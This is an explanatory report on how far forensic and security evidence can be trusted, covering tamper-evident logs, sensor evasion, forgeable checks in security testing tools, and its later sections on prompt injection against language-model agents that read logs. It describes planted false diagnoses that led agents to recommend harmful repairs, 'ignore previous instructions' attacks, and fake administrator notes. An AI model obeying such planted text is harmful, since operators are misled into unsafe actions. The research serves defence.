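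The rule for AND also reverses when an attacker wants to cause a false alert. The attacker can escape a rule that joins two conditions with AND by avoiding either one, but has to satisfy both to trigger it. If falsely satisfying one condition takes 1 unit of effort and the other takes 50, a false alert takes at least 50 units with AND and 1 with OR. Adding conditions with AND can therefore make an alert harder to fake while making the rule easier to escape. Requiring both conditions gives little protection against false alerts in the ADFind example, because one person can choose both the file name and the options, or simply run ADFind.

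### Accurate records of misleading things

A record can mislead because someone tampered with the channel that produced it, or because its content was misleading from the start. Kernel-level and out-of-band sensors mainly protect the channel. Heinzl and Nissl observe that when detection systems trust the kernel and its logs, they are trusting the record rather than the behaviour it describes. For example, an uncompromised kernel will accurately record an attacker using ordinary system functions to change a file's timestamps.

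The fields in a process-start event come from several sources. The kernel assigns the process number and the time, and takes the account from the sign-in that led to the process. Whoever starts the program chooses its file name and command line. The recorded parent process is normally reliable, but Windows lets a program with sufficient rights start a process and name a different program's process as its parent. In the company's case, the claim that the remote-access program started the script therefore deserves slightly less trust than the claim that the script ran.

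The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time* scores a rule that checks the names of named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. The rule looks for names that match patterns associated with Cobalt Strike, an attack-simulation tool that real intruders also use. The Center placed the rule in the kernel column because the records come from a kernel component. The kernel records the names accurately, but they are the only useful content in the records, and attackers choose them and can easily change them. Some of the names in the rule are meant to deceive by imitating those of Windows services. The rule scores 1K.

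A reliable channel can still expose false content if it records how that content was produced. If the server's kernel logged the operation that changed the copying script's timestamps, the entry would contradict the file's afternoon timestamps. Heinzl and Nissl caution that the investigator should first rule out clock errors, confusion between two files, and harmless operations that preserve old timestamps.

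The earlier formula for the likelihood ratio can separate the two problems. Take the kernel event as *e*, which favours an outsider (O) over the employee (I). If the employee is guilty, let *c* be the chance that they falsified the record, *s* the chance that they staged the event it describes, and *g* the chance that it happened innocently:

P(e | I) = c + (1 − c)(s + (1 − s) g)

LR = P(e | O) / P(e | I)

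Suppose, with invented figures, that P(e | O) is 0.5, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.02. If the evidence comes from an application log that the employee could easily edit, *c* might be 0.2, which gives a ratio of 1.7. With a kernel sensor, *c* might fall to 0.001, which raises the ratio to 4.2. A sensor that nobody could falsify would still give 4.2, because nearly all the remaining doubt concerns staging. If the investigator then traces the unfamiliar device that signed in that night and reduces *s* to 0.01, the ratio rises to about 16. Once the channel is fairly secure, finding out who arranged the event raises the ratio more than improving the sensor does.

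### Hiding an attack among true records

The best experimental evidence on how accurate records can mislead comes from mimicry attacks, in which an attacker surrounds malicious activity with activity that looks normal. The attacker is trying to evade a detector rather than frame someone, but everything in the log happened.

In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors that use provenance graphs. The nodes in these graphs are processes, files and network connections, and the links are events from the system's audit log. The detectors learn what normal graphs look like and raise an alert when a new graph differs too much. Goyal and colleagues assumed that the operating system and its logs were uncompromised. The attacker could read the logs to learn what was normal and add activity through processes they controlled, but could not remove events.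 The attack also still had to succeed.

All five detectors missed all of the more than 100 attack graphs. But 100 of those graphs record the same attack on a web browser, so the sample is less varied than it may appear. The other main test used a single, more realistic intrusion by a professional team in a US defence research exercise. Still, secure logging did not make these detectors' verdicts secure. The detectors reduce a large graph to a compact summary, which an attacker can change by adding enough activity. The malicious events were still in the logs, so an investigator could in principle have found them by examining the original records.

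Newer detectors judge individual processes and files instead of whole graphs. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban tested four of these, again assuming uncompromised sensors. Their attack reduced recall, the share of malicious items that a detector finds, by 59 percent on average and to zero in the worst case. It barely changed the number of false alarms, so defenders would have had little warning. In most of the tests, the attacker knew how the detector worked, which many attackers would not.

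Several developers report better results for their own systems. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), a detector that combines several views of each item lost some accuracy under the 2023 attack but still found the malicious behaviour. The detector in *ProvAgent* (2026) remained stable under the same attack on one dataset. It learns how each kind of program normally behaves, so innocent-looking activity that is unusual for a program can increase suspicion. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that retraining its detector on attacks that had evaded it improved recall on such attacks by 22.2 percent.

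In these tests, the newer detectors resisted an attack designed for older ones. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks designed for newer detectors reduced recall by over 35 percent more than earlier methods did, while adding about one-seventh as much activity. They did not test the detectors from the two 2026 papers, so it is unclear how well those detectors would withstand an attacker who had studied them.

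Investigators should therefore give little weight to the amount of normal activity around a suspicious event if the suspect could have produced it. In the company's case, a hundred ordinary document searches by the remote-access program would not make the activity look more like the employee's work. Anyone controlling the program could have run the searches, and the kernel would have recorded them correctly whoever was responsible.

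### When the sensor fails or was never there

Both mimicry studies assume that the sensors keep working, as is common in this field. Heinzl and Nissl examined 38 papers on provenance-based detectors and found that 28 treated the evidence as trustworthy or placed its manipulation out of scope. None stated which conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged. They suggest stating whether the attacker can change file metadata, delete or delay individual records, control one logger or host, or control every sensor. If the attacker controls every sensor, records alone cannot show that an event took place when nobody else observed it.

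Taking control of the kernel is hard from an ordinary account but easier from an administrator account. Windows lets administrators install drivers, which are programs that run inside the kernel to operate hardware or provide special functions, though it normally requires drivers to have a trusted signature. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* describes a break-in by the CACTUS ransomware group in which the intruders disabled two endpoint security products at different locations. One method used a genuine, signed driver from anti-cheat software for games. The endpoint products' records were then almost useless for working out what had happened.

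The investigation was saved by thorough audit logging on one site's domain controllers, the servers that check sign-ins and permissions on a Windows network. Those logs came from different machines, so disabling the endpoint products did not stop them. A single case from a consultancy cannot establish how often intruders interfere with sensors, but it shows that doing so can take little effort if a suitable signed driver already exists. Disabling a sensor is also easier than making it produce false records that agree with every other source.

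A missing record is weaker evidence that a program never ran if an intruder might have disabled the sensor. Suppose a working sensor records 95 of every 100 program starts. If it has no record of a program, the likelihood ratio in favour of the program never having run is 1 / 0.05, or 20. If there is also a 20 percent chance that an intruder disabled the sensor before running the program, the probability of having no record of a program that ran rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the ratio falls to about 4. Evidence that the sensor was recording other programs at the time would partly restore the ratio. Evidence that the sensor's software was running helps less, because an intruder may have stopped it from recording without shutting it down.

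Sensors also miss events even when nobody interferes with them. Heinzl and Nissl note that trusted logging components can lose records when they run out of capacity, or in the short interval before the system saves an event's record. Coverage is usually uneven too. A company may have sensors on its servers but none on its printers or contractors' laptops, and a tap at the edge of the network does not capture traffic between two machines inside it.

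Many of these gaps exist because of cost. The *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), advises teams to review high-volume network records before storing them and to avoid loading large quantities of low-value ones, such as logs of media streaming, content delivery networks and file sharing. This is sensible for everyday detection, since most of this traffic is harmless. But someone stealing customer files might well send them through a popular file-sharing service, and a company that had discarded those logs could not later distinguish that transfer from thousands of ordinary ones.

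## What does a tamper-evident log prove, and what does it leave open?

An intruder may change a record after a sensor has recorded an event correctly. A tamper-evident log lets someone with the right outside information detect the change, but it does not prevent it. The log also cannot show that an entry was true when the server wrote it.

### Four entries in a chain

Suppose the company's server wrote four log entries on the night of the theft:

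1. The remote-access program starts.
2. The copying script starts.
3. The script connects to an unfamiliar address.
4. The script ends.

A hash chain gives each entry a hash that also covers the hash before it:

h1 = H(entry 1)

h2 = H(h1, entry 2)

h3 = H(h2, entry 3)

h4 = H(h3, entry 4)

If someone changes entry 2, then h2, h3 and h4 all change. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who controls the server can rewrite entry 2 and recalculate all three hashes. A chain whose hashes all come from the compromised server therefore can't prove that the entries are unchanged. The verifier needs a copy of h4 that was stored off the server before the intruder could replace it. If she has only h2, she can check the first two entries but not the last two.

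*CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) describes a logging design that periodically signs the state of such a chain. Each signature covers the entries before it, and later entries aren't covered until the next signature.

### Keys that the server erases

A server can also protect its own entries with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. A fixed key would no longer protect the entries once an intruder found it on the server. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) and *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) address this by having the server keep replacing its key. In a simple version, the server tags entry 1 with key K1, computes K2 = H(K1), and erases K1. It then tags entry 2 with K2, and so on.

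Suppose an intruder takes over the server just after entry 3. The server now holds only K4, and nobody can reverse the hash function to recover K3. The intruder can write a false entry 4 with a valid tag, but can't make valid tags for altered versions of entries 1 to 3. Cryptographers call this property forward security. Schneier and Kelsey's method also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

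The verifier must hold K1, from which she can derive every later key. She must also keep it secret, because anyone with K1 can forge the whole log. The verifier could therefore forge it herself, which could be a problem in court if the other side does not trust her.

Separate tags don't reveal deletions from the end of the log. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the first two entries still have valid tags, and the log just looks shorter. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Nitro that avoids this by combining the tags into one running total. When entry 3 is added, the server overwrites the total for the first two entries with one that covers all three. An intruder who then deletes entry 3 can't work out the earlier total, which they would need to make the shortened log look valid.

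Nitro also saves the total periodically, encrypted so that an intruder cannot reuse an old one. These saved totals help the verifier locate damage. For example, if the total saved after entry 2 is correct but the final total is wrong, the verifier can still rely on entries 1 and 2.

### A tree with short proofs

Checking one entry against the end of a hash chain means recomputing every hash after it, which is slow for a long log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a history tree instead. With our four entries:

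left = H(H(entry 1), H(entry 2))

right = H(H(entry 3), H(entry 4))

root = H(left, right)

An outside auditor who holds the root can check entry 3 with just two hashes, that of entry 4 and *left*. She combines them with entry 3 and sees whether the result matches her root. When the log had only two entries, its root was *left*. If she also kept that root, the logger can prove that the longer log extends the old one by giving her *right*. According to Crosby and Wallach, a logger should be able to prove that an entry is still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier state.

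The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. In a log of about a million entries, proving that one is present takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach reported speeds of over 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

| Method | What the verifier must hold | What she needs to check one entry in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A recent hash that left the server before the intrusion | Every entry from that one to the recent hash |
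| Erased keys, with separate tags | The first key, kept secret | The entry, its tag and its position |
| History tree | A root that the logger can't replace | The entry and 20 hashes |

Auditors of a history tree also need to compare roots with one another, because a dishonest logger could otherwise keep two versions of the log and show each auditor the one that matches her root.

### The interval before protection

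An entry gets none of this protection until the logging system has processed it. On Linux, the kernel normally puts a new event in a memory buffer, and a separate program collects it later. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that events spent 25 to 250 milliseconds there. An intruder who took full control of the machine within that time could remove or change the events that recorded how they did it. Secure logging systems were vulnerable too, because they protected events only after collecting them. *Faster Yet Safer*, a later paper on secure logging, states that the attack broke every existing system except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues built in response.

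KennyLoggings tags each event inside the kernel before it enters the buffer. Paccagnella and colleagues found that this added 340 nanoseconds per event. The total overhead depended on how many threads (parallel streams of work) were competing to tag events. The time to read a single byte rose by 20 to 48 percent.

Some systems still tag entries in batches. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing*, documentation for a security-focused computing platform, describes sealing log entries at an interval that an administrator can set. If the interval were 15 minutes, an intruder who took over 14 minutes after the last seal could change the entries written in those 14 minutes.

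Tagging an event immediately makes a later change detectable, but the intruder can still erase the event. The verifier would then know that something is missing without knowing what. To preserve the event itself, the system has to move it quickly to a place the intruder cannot reach. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, call the time this takes the tamper window. They compared several systems with their own, WinSeal, and the table gives their figures:

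| System | Time in which an intruder could erase an event | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| auditd, Linux's standard logger | 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load | Over 300% |
| eAudit, a faster logger | Typically 75 milliseconds under heavy load and 7 seconds when idle | 8.4% |
| WinSeal | Typically under 1 millisecond under heavy load and 3.6 when idle | 9.5%, or 15% with tagging |
| Nitro | About 1,000 times WinSeal's | 6% |

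WinSeal is based on eAudit, which keeps a separate buffer for each processor core. If a core is idle, nothing empties its buffer, so eAudit's window was longest when the machine was mostly idle. WinSeal lets active cores empty the buffers of idle ones, and a background program does this when the whole machine is idle. WinSeal then sends the events to a remote server that accepts new records but does not let the sending machine change old ones.

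To judge whether these windows were short enough, Mishra and Sekar timed known ways of gaining full control of a Linux machine. The three fastest of the 15 they considered took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, including the time to stop the logger. WinSeal's window was under 5 milliseconds in at least 90 percent of measurements. The longest window was just under 10 milliseconds, so the fastest attack could sometimes have finished before the window closed. A network interruption extends the window because events have to wait on the machine. Mishra and Sekar therefore recommend adding tags on important servers and on machines with unreliable connections.

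Other designs use special hardware. *HardLog* describes a separate audit device that stores the most critical events before the system continues. Mishra and Sekar report that it aims to store the rest within 15 milliseconds, and that it needs a modified kernel. OmniLog moves each event into a protected area of the machine that even a compromised operating system cannot read. Instead of copying every event, the system in *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) removes the operating system's access to the log buffer by a fixed deadline. These designs offer strong protection, but few companies have the hardware.

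The overhead figures depend heavily on the test. The papers on KennyLoggings and a similar system, QuickLog2, reported overheads of about 10 percent. Mishra and Sekar got similar results with the same light workloads. With eight busy cores, however, the overhead rose to about 3,000 percent because both systems tag events one at a time. Mishra and Sekar's comparison with Nitro was less direct, and each team reports the strengths of its own system. A company should test a logger at the company's busiest times before relying on these numbers.

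### When a failed check is not an attack

Busy loggers also lose events when no one is attacking. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, Nitro lost almost no events, while other loggers lost between 31 and 98 percent. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one lost event desynchronizes the logger and the verifier, so every later entry fails the check. WinSeal numbers its events and chooses each key by number, so a lost event leaves a gap in the numbering and the verifier can still check the entries after it.

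Lost events therefore make a failed check weaker evidence of an intrusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that intruders damage the log in 60 of every 100 intrusions. If lost events cause the check to fail in 1 of every 100 logs, whether or not there was an intrusion, a failure is about 60 times as likely with an intrusion as without one. If lost events cause failures in 50 of every 100 logs, a failure is only 1.6 times as likely. Someone without administrator rights may also be able to overload the server so that it drops events.

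Defenders can destroy evidence too, by shutting down a suspicious program before anyone has copied its memory. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested this with containers, which are isolated packages of running software. They lost the planted evidence in all 1,000 trials when copying and shutdown began together, but saved it in all 1,000 when the shutdown had to wait for the copy. In a related test, the wait added 0.14 seconds. Delaying the shutdown can't help if the malicious program destroys itself first.

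### Extra copies and where they meet

Moving a record off the machine protects it only if the route is safe. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023) analyses such routes for remote attestation, in which a computer sends an outside appraiser evidence that its software is intact. In the paper's main example, a trusted component in the kernel inspects a virus checker, which runs outside the kernel and inspects the rest of the system.

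In the first design, the kernel component gives its result to the virus checker, which forwards it to the appraiser. If an attacker has taken over the virus checker, the result will show this, but the attacker can change the result before forwarding it, without breaking into anything else.

The second design sends another copy through an asset-inventory program. The attacker now has to change both copies, so they must also take over the inventory program or a component that later receives its output. If the inventory program is easy to take over, the extra copy adds little protection. In the third design, the kernel signs its result before giving it to the virus checker. The virus checker can't use the kernel's signing key, so the appraiser would notice any change it made.

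Suppose taking over the inventory program requires 2 units of effort and taking over the kernel requires 50. The second copy raises the forging cost from 0 to at most 2, while the signature raises it to 50. The forging cost of a record with several copies is the least effort needed to take over a set of components through which an attacker could change every copy. An investigator should therefore check whether the same access would let an attacker change more than one copy. If the company stores its kernel events on two servers with the same administrator password, the second copy adds almost no protection against someone who has that password.

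The paper also gives a method for adding signatures wherever evidence would otherwise leave a protected area unsigned. However, it proves that in most cases no arrangement can remove every opportunity for tampering. Other components in the area where a measurement was made can use the same signing key, so they can change the result and sign it again. A designer can at best confine tampering to that area. The analysis also excludes components that report false measurements, since a signature would protect a false report as well as a true one.

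### What a sealed entry is worth

Protection against later changes addresses only part of the doubt about a record. In the earlier calculation for the kernel event, *c* was the chance that a guilty employee had falsified the record to suggest an outsider. We can divide *c* into *a*, the chance that the entry was false when the server wrote it, and *b*, the chance that the employee changed a true entry later without detection:

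c = a + (1 − a) b

A tamper-evident log reduces *b* but does nothing to *a*. With the other invented figures unchanged, and a 10 percent chance that the employee staged the event, the likelihood ratios in favour of an outsider are:

| Entry | a | b | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, written before the employee controlled the logger | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| Protected, written before the employee controlled the logger | 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.9 |
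| Protected, written after the employee controlled the logger | 0.20 | 0.001 | 1.7 |

The protected entry written before the takeover is worth nearly as much as a record nobody could falsify, which would have a ratio of 4.2, but the one written afterwards is worth no more than an ordinary editable entry.

The investigator therefore needs to know when the takeover happened, which Crosby and Wallach assume nobody knows. If there is a 30 percent chance that the employee already controlled the logger when it wrote the entry, the ratio falls from 3.9 to about 2.8. She should also allow for the tamper window, the delay before a new entry is protected. If the window is five seconds, an intruder could erase anything logged in the five seconds before the takeover. Those entries are often the most useful, because they may show how the intruder gained control.

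A hash chain can also preserve an entry that was false from the start, even if nobody had taken over the server. On Casey's older Unix systems, a hash chain would have protected an ordinary user's fabricated entry just as well as the true ones. A cryptographically signed entry gets a C4 on Casey's scale, but that grade is too high if an untrusted person could choose what the server signed.

An outside copy of a hash can still help expose false timestamps. If the verifier received the hash at six o'clock, nobody can later add an entry to the part of the log it covers. Suppose the copying script's timestamps put its creation at three. If the logger records every new file and was working that afternoon, that part of the log should contain an entry for the script. Its absence would be good evidence that the timestamps are false.

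A tamper-evident log does not always prove the order of its entries. Mishra and Sekar point out that Nitro protects the order of events only within each processor core. If the remote-access program and the copying script started on different cores, Nitro's tags could not prove which started first. WinSeal numbers entries in a single sequence across all cores, so it can prove the order even in that case.

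The SolarWinds attack shows why investigators need to compare logs as well as protect them. Srinivasan and Paramadilok describe how intruders forged the tokens a cloud service uses to identify users, which let them sign in as anyone. As with a stolen password, the cloud log would name the account's owner, and a hash chain would preserve that entry. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore recommended comparing cloud sign-ins with records from the systems that issue tokens and check passwords. A genuine sign-in should leave matching records in both places, and to supply the missing record, an intruder would have to falsify a second system's log.

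## How much must an attacker control to change an automated verdict?

Comparing one system's log with another's makes forgery harder, but many automated security tools reach a verdict by reading text from a single system, often the one they are examining. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) measured how much of that text an attacker must write to change the verdict.

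One study examined a tool that runs test attacks on web services to find weaknesses. Language models judge whether each attack would work, and fixed rules then check the service's response for confirmation. The tool treats a model's judgment as an opinion but reports a rule's confirmation as fact. Companies may use the "confirmed" label to decide what to fix first, so an attacker who can produce false confirmations can make staff spend time on weaknesses that do not exist.

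The attacker in the study can write the response the tool reads, for example by taking over another service that supplies the response's contents. They can't see the random values the tool generates for each run, reach the tool's own servers, or change what the real service has stored.

### When an attacker can forge a check

Fujiyama and Shamim's criterion combines two yes-or-no questions. *R* is 1 if data the attacker controls reaches the decision, and *K* is 1 if the attacker can know the value that decides it. A check is forgeable when both are 1:

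G = R × K

In one check, the tool looks for leaked private data by requesting a page without signing in and searching the response for any of 12 markers of sensitive data. The attacker writes the response, so *R* is 1, and can guess or look up the markers, so *K* is 1. By including one marker, the attacker can make the tool report a leak when the service has exposed nothing private. An honest service can also trigger the check by stating that it returns no passwords.

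Another check tests whether one user can change another user's record. The tool tries to write a value into the record, then makes a separate, authorised request to see whether the service stored it. A false response to the first request doesn't change the verdict, because the verdict depends on the second. Both *R* and *K* are 0, but only one needs to be 0 to stop the attacker from forging the result. For example, when a check searches the response for a random marker generated for that run, the attacker writes the response but doesn't know the marker.

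The criterion is who could have written the evidence, which a programmer can determine from the tool's source code. It doesn't cover staged actions. That doesn't matter in a security test, because a service that someone deliberately made vulnerable is still vulnerable, but investigators of a break-in have to consider whether actions were staged.

### How well the criterion predicted forgeries

| Checks tested | Predicted forgeable | Forgeries that worked | Predicted unforgeable | Forgeries that worked |
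|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in the tool | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 held out | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 10,925 in public templates | 10,340 | 10,325 | 585 | 0 |

The first row proves little because Fujiyama and Shamim developed the criterion on those 15 checks. For the second row, they fixed their predictions before writing any attacks. When one prediction failed, they allowed the attacker to insert a line break and applied the change to all seven checks in that part of the software. All 16 predictions were then correct, compared with 13 under the original rules. The change is reasonable because real attackers can often insert line breaks, but 13 is the fairer score for predictions made in advance. A result that good would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

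The public templates are detection rules that 1,611 contributors wrote for a widely available scanner. The criterion was 99.9 percent accurate on them, but calling every check forgeable would have been 94.5 percent accurate. The 585 unforgeable checks resisted forgery by definition, since the simulated attacker couldn't write to the channels they read. The forgeries were tested against the templates' written specifications, not on live machines. A more informative result is that 95.8 percent of the 12,203 checks in the full collection read only what the scanned machine had written.

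The number of values a check used was a poor guide to its safety. One check in the tool used 14 markers and could not be forged, while another only compared the response time with a single threshold and could be.

### Fixed rules against language-model judges

Fujiyama and Shamim then let the attacker write a growing share of the response. They used 147 findings that the rule and all eight language-model judges had correctly declined to confirm. The rule broke when the attacker controlled 2 percent of the response, or about six characters in one of typical length. The median for the judges was 50 percent, or about 157 characters. "Broke" here means reaching half of the eventual rise in false confirmations, and that rise varied widely:

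| Decider | Attacker's share when it broke | Total rise in false confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2% | 100 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 45 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 84 points |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 68 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 50% | 54 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60% | 22 points |
| Three other judges | Did not break | Under 3 points |

The median covers only the five judges that broke, so it understates how well the group did in this test. But the test used a fixed list of attack texts. Fujiyama and Shamim also searched for the shortest text that would change each verdict, using four judges and 12 findings per judge. They fooled every judge on eight or nine of the 12 findings, and the median text length ranged from 20 to 79 characters across judges. One of the four was DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, which had not broken in the first test, so its good result there was partly due to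 weak attacks. In the same search, three characters were enough to change the verdict of the weakest versions of the rule.

Some judges also resisted forgery partly because they confirmed fewer findings of any kind. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 confirmed only 61 percent of the findings that the tool had confirmed. Gemma 2 confirmed 97 percent, but the attacks fooled it 29 percent of the time on average. A panel of six judges deciding by majority confirmed 55 percent, and the attacks fooled it 6 percent of the time.

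The minimum number of characters, which Fujiyama and Shamim call the attacker's budget, is only part of what makes evidence hard to forge. It doesn't measure how hard it is to get into a position to write the response. Anyone who can write the whole response can type 157 characters about as easily as six. The number matters more when the attacker controls only one short field in a record that others wrote, such as a username in a sign-in log. If the company's investigators used a rule that blamed the employee whenever the script contained the right initials, an intruder could satisfy it with two characters. A language model that read the script alongside the network-tap record would at least have some text that the intruder didn't write.

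### Why combining a rule with judges made forgery easier

Fujiyama and Shamim tested a system that combined both methods, consulting the rule first and asking a panel of judges when the rule did not confirm a finding. Attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the rule alone and 6 percent for the panel alone. Because either part could confirm a finding, an attacker only had to fool the easier one, and the panel added a few false confirmations of its own. Requiring both parts to agree made forgery harder, but then the system confirmed none of the findings.

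Rewriting the rule did not solve the problem either. Fujiyama and Shamim tried six versions of the check for private data. Two versions searched for words, and one sentence of ordinary English fooled them in 88 percent of cases. Two others checked the response's structure. The sentence did not affect them, but one added field fooled them in 80 percent of cases. The last two looked for values shaped like passwords or keys. The sentence did not affect them either, but they gave false alarms on 79 and 66 percent of unaltered responses, because web services often return long identifiers that look similar. All six versions had to infer a leak from text that the attacker could write.

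### The cost of relying on evidence the attacker cannot write

Fujiyama and Shamim's remedy is to confirm a finding only if an unforgeable check supports it or at least two forgeable checks agree. This reduced successful attacks from 97 percent to 0 across 1,932 attacked cases. It also reduced sensitivity, the share of supposedly real findings that the tool confirms. The table separates the parts of the policy:

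| Policy | Successful attacks | Constructed findings confirmed | Observed findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 97% | 5 of 5 | 39 of 39 |
| Unforgeable checks only | 0% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 39 |
| At least two checks agree | 0% | 3 of 5 | 7 of 39 |
| Either of the previous two | 0% | 5 of 5 | 7 of 39 |

For the 39 observed findings, all seven confirmations came from agreement between checks and none from an unforgeable check. This makes the 0 percent less reassuring, because one person can write evidence for all the forgeable checks that read the same response, as with the timestamps and initials in the company's case. An attacker who knew the policy could target two checks together. In a separate experiment on a rule with three conditions, the attacker could satisfy all three by writing one field in 58 percent of cases, because the other conditions were already true. Three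 fields were enough in every case. Only the policy that relies on unforgeable checks alone is secure by design against this attacker, and it confirmed none of the observed findings.

We can express the trade-off as likelihood ratios. Under the original rules, a confirmation is certain for a real finding and 97 percent likely for a false one that someone has attacked, so the ratio is about 1.03 and the confirmation is almost worthless as evidence. If only 30 percent of false findings are attacked, and the rules never confirm the others, the ratio rises to about 3.4. Under the stricter policy, a confirmation would be strong evidence if the attack rate really were close to 0. But the policy fails to confirm 82 percent of real findings, so a missing confirmation has a ratio of about 0.82 and is only very weak evidence against the weakness.

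A third verdict, "escalate", recovers the lost findings. The tool sends a case to an analyst if any check supports it but the evidence falls short of confirmation. In the tests, the tool missed none of the 39 observed findings and confirmed no forgeries. But it escalated 32 of the observed findings along with 97 percent of attacked cases, so analysts would receive real and forged cases together. An attacker could also waste analysts' time by producing many forgeries. Because the tool escalated nearly all attacked cases and none of the false findings left unaltered, Fujiyama and Shamim describe escalation as happening only under attack, but that description doesn't fit the 32 observed findings.

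### What limits these results

The protection fails if the attacker controls the machine being tested. Some otherwise unforgeable checks test whether a service will contact an address belonging to the tester or return a random value. The request contains the address or value, so the attacker's machine can do either without having the weakness. When Fujiyama and Shamim allowed for this, they could forge another 569 of the public checks, which meant an attacker could forge all of them.

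Investigators of a break-in often face the harder case, in which the intruder controls the company's server. Sending the server a random value and getting it back then proves nothing, so out-of-band records matter more.

The percentages also come from one tool, and 84 percent of the test evidence comes from one application. The judges were open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters. Fujiyama and Shamim make no claim about the much larger commercial models.

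The labels are a further weakness. The 39 observed findings count as real because the tool's own rules confirmed them, so the original rules automatically score 100 percent, even though the study shows that many of those rules are forgeable. Two experts were supposed to label a sample independently, but that work is unfinished. Shamim works for the company that develops the tool, and Fujiyama is an unpaid volunteer there. They published serious flaws in their own product, but outsiders have to ask for the code to repeat the tests.

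These limits affect the exact rates more than the basic weakness. In a live demonstration, the tool fetched five false responses over a network connection and confirmed three of them, though none disclosed any data.

### Language models that read attacker-written telemetry

Language models that diagnose faults in computer systems have the same weakness. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied models that read logs and other telemetry to work out why a service is failing and how to repair it. Their attacker was an outsider who had no account and did not know how the system worked internally. Services often record text from failed requests, such as a nonexistent username, so an outsider can get text into the telemetry by making requests that fail.

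The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for the failures and recommended a harmful repair, such as downgrading a program to a version with known security flaws. Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on three applications, two agent designs and two models. The agent recommended or carried out the harmful repair in 90 percent of 180 trials. The rate was 96 percent with GPT-4o and 84 percent with GPT-4.1, the stronger model. Two models are too few to establish that stronger models resist the attack better, and both are now several generations old.

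The attacker needed to control very little of the telemetry. On a shopping application, only about 5.5 percent of the attacker's requests left planted text in the records, yet 92 percent of attacks succeeded. The success rate was lowest, at 82 percent, on a hotel-booking application that recorded only the web addresses of requests. Encoding the planted text as part of an address garbled much of it. How hard the evidence was to forge therefore depended on the format of the field as well as on who could write to it.

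In some trials the agent made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details. For example, when the planted text blamed an outdated web server, the agent looked up the server's exact version and included it in its report. That detail shows only which version was running, but a reader might take it as independent support for the diagnosis. Investigators should check whether a confirmed detail supports the disputed claim.

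The experiment probably made deception easier than it would be in a real break-in. The applications had no underlying fault to compete with the planted explanation, and the correct answer was that someone was sending bad requests. An agent investigating a real theft would usually find some evidence of what the intruder did. But that evidence may not be enough to correct the agent's conclusion if the agent gives an attacker's explanation the same weight as a kernel event.

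### False data and embedded instructions

An attacker can mislead a language model with false data about what happened, or with an embedded instruction that tells the model what to do or conclude. The altered timestamps in the company's case are false data and contain no instruction. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant chooses software libraries by their past success rates. An attacker falsely reports that secure libraries failed and a malicious one worked. The assistant then recommends the malicious library without being told to, and its reasoning from the false reports may be sound.

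Pasquini and colleagues planted text that falls between the two, since it combined a false diagnosis with a suggested repair. They also tried ten standard instruction attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, three times each on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to fool. None of these attacks succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. The false diagnosis worked much better because it looked like an answer to the question the agent was investigating.

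Filters that look for embedded instructions also missed most of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, both commercial-grade, caught none, and a third filter, from academic researchers, caught 15 percent. A log line that passes such a filter may still be false. When Pasquini and colleagues masked the fields that outsiders could write to, all the attacks failed.

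Instructions can still work when they appear to come from someone in authority. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made GPT-4o mini label a malicious log entry as harmless. Notes falsely attributed to a security administrator did so in 68 percent of cases without defences and in 15 to 33 percent with them. The study used one small model and synthetic logs. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes a demonstration in which text planted on a disk led a forensic agent to relabel incriminating pictures as harmless.

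These attacks require different responses. A model that learns to treat everything in a log as data may stop following instructions hidden there, but it can still rely on a false timestamp. To discount the timestamp correctly, it also needs information about who could have written it.

### Tests on newer models

The nearest test on more recent models is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gave 23 language models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers, along with alerts from a security product. The models had to reconstruct each break-in and plan the repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4 percent across detection and planning. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers.

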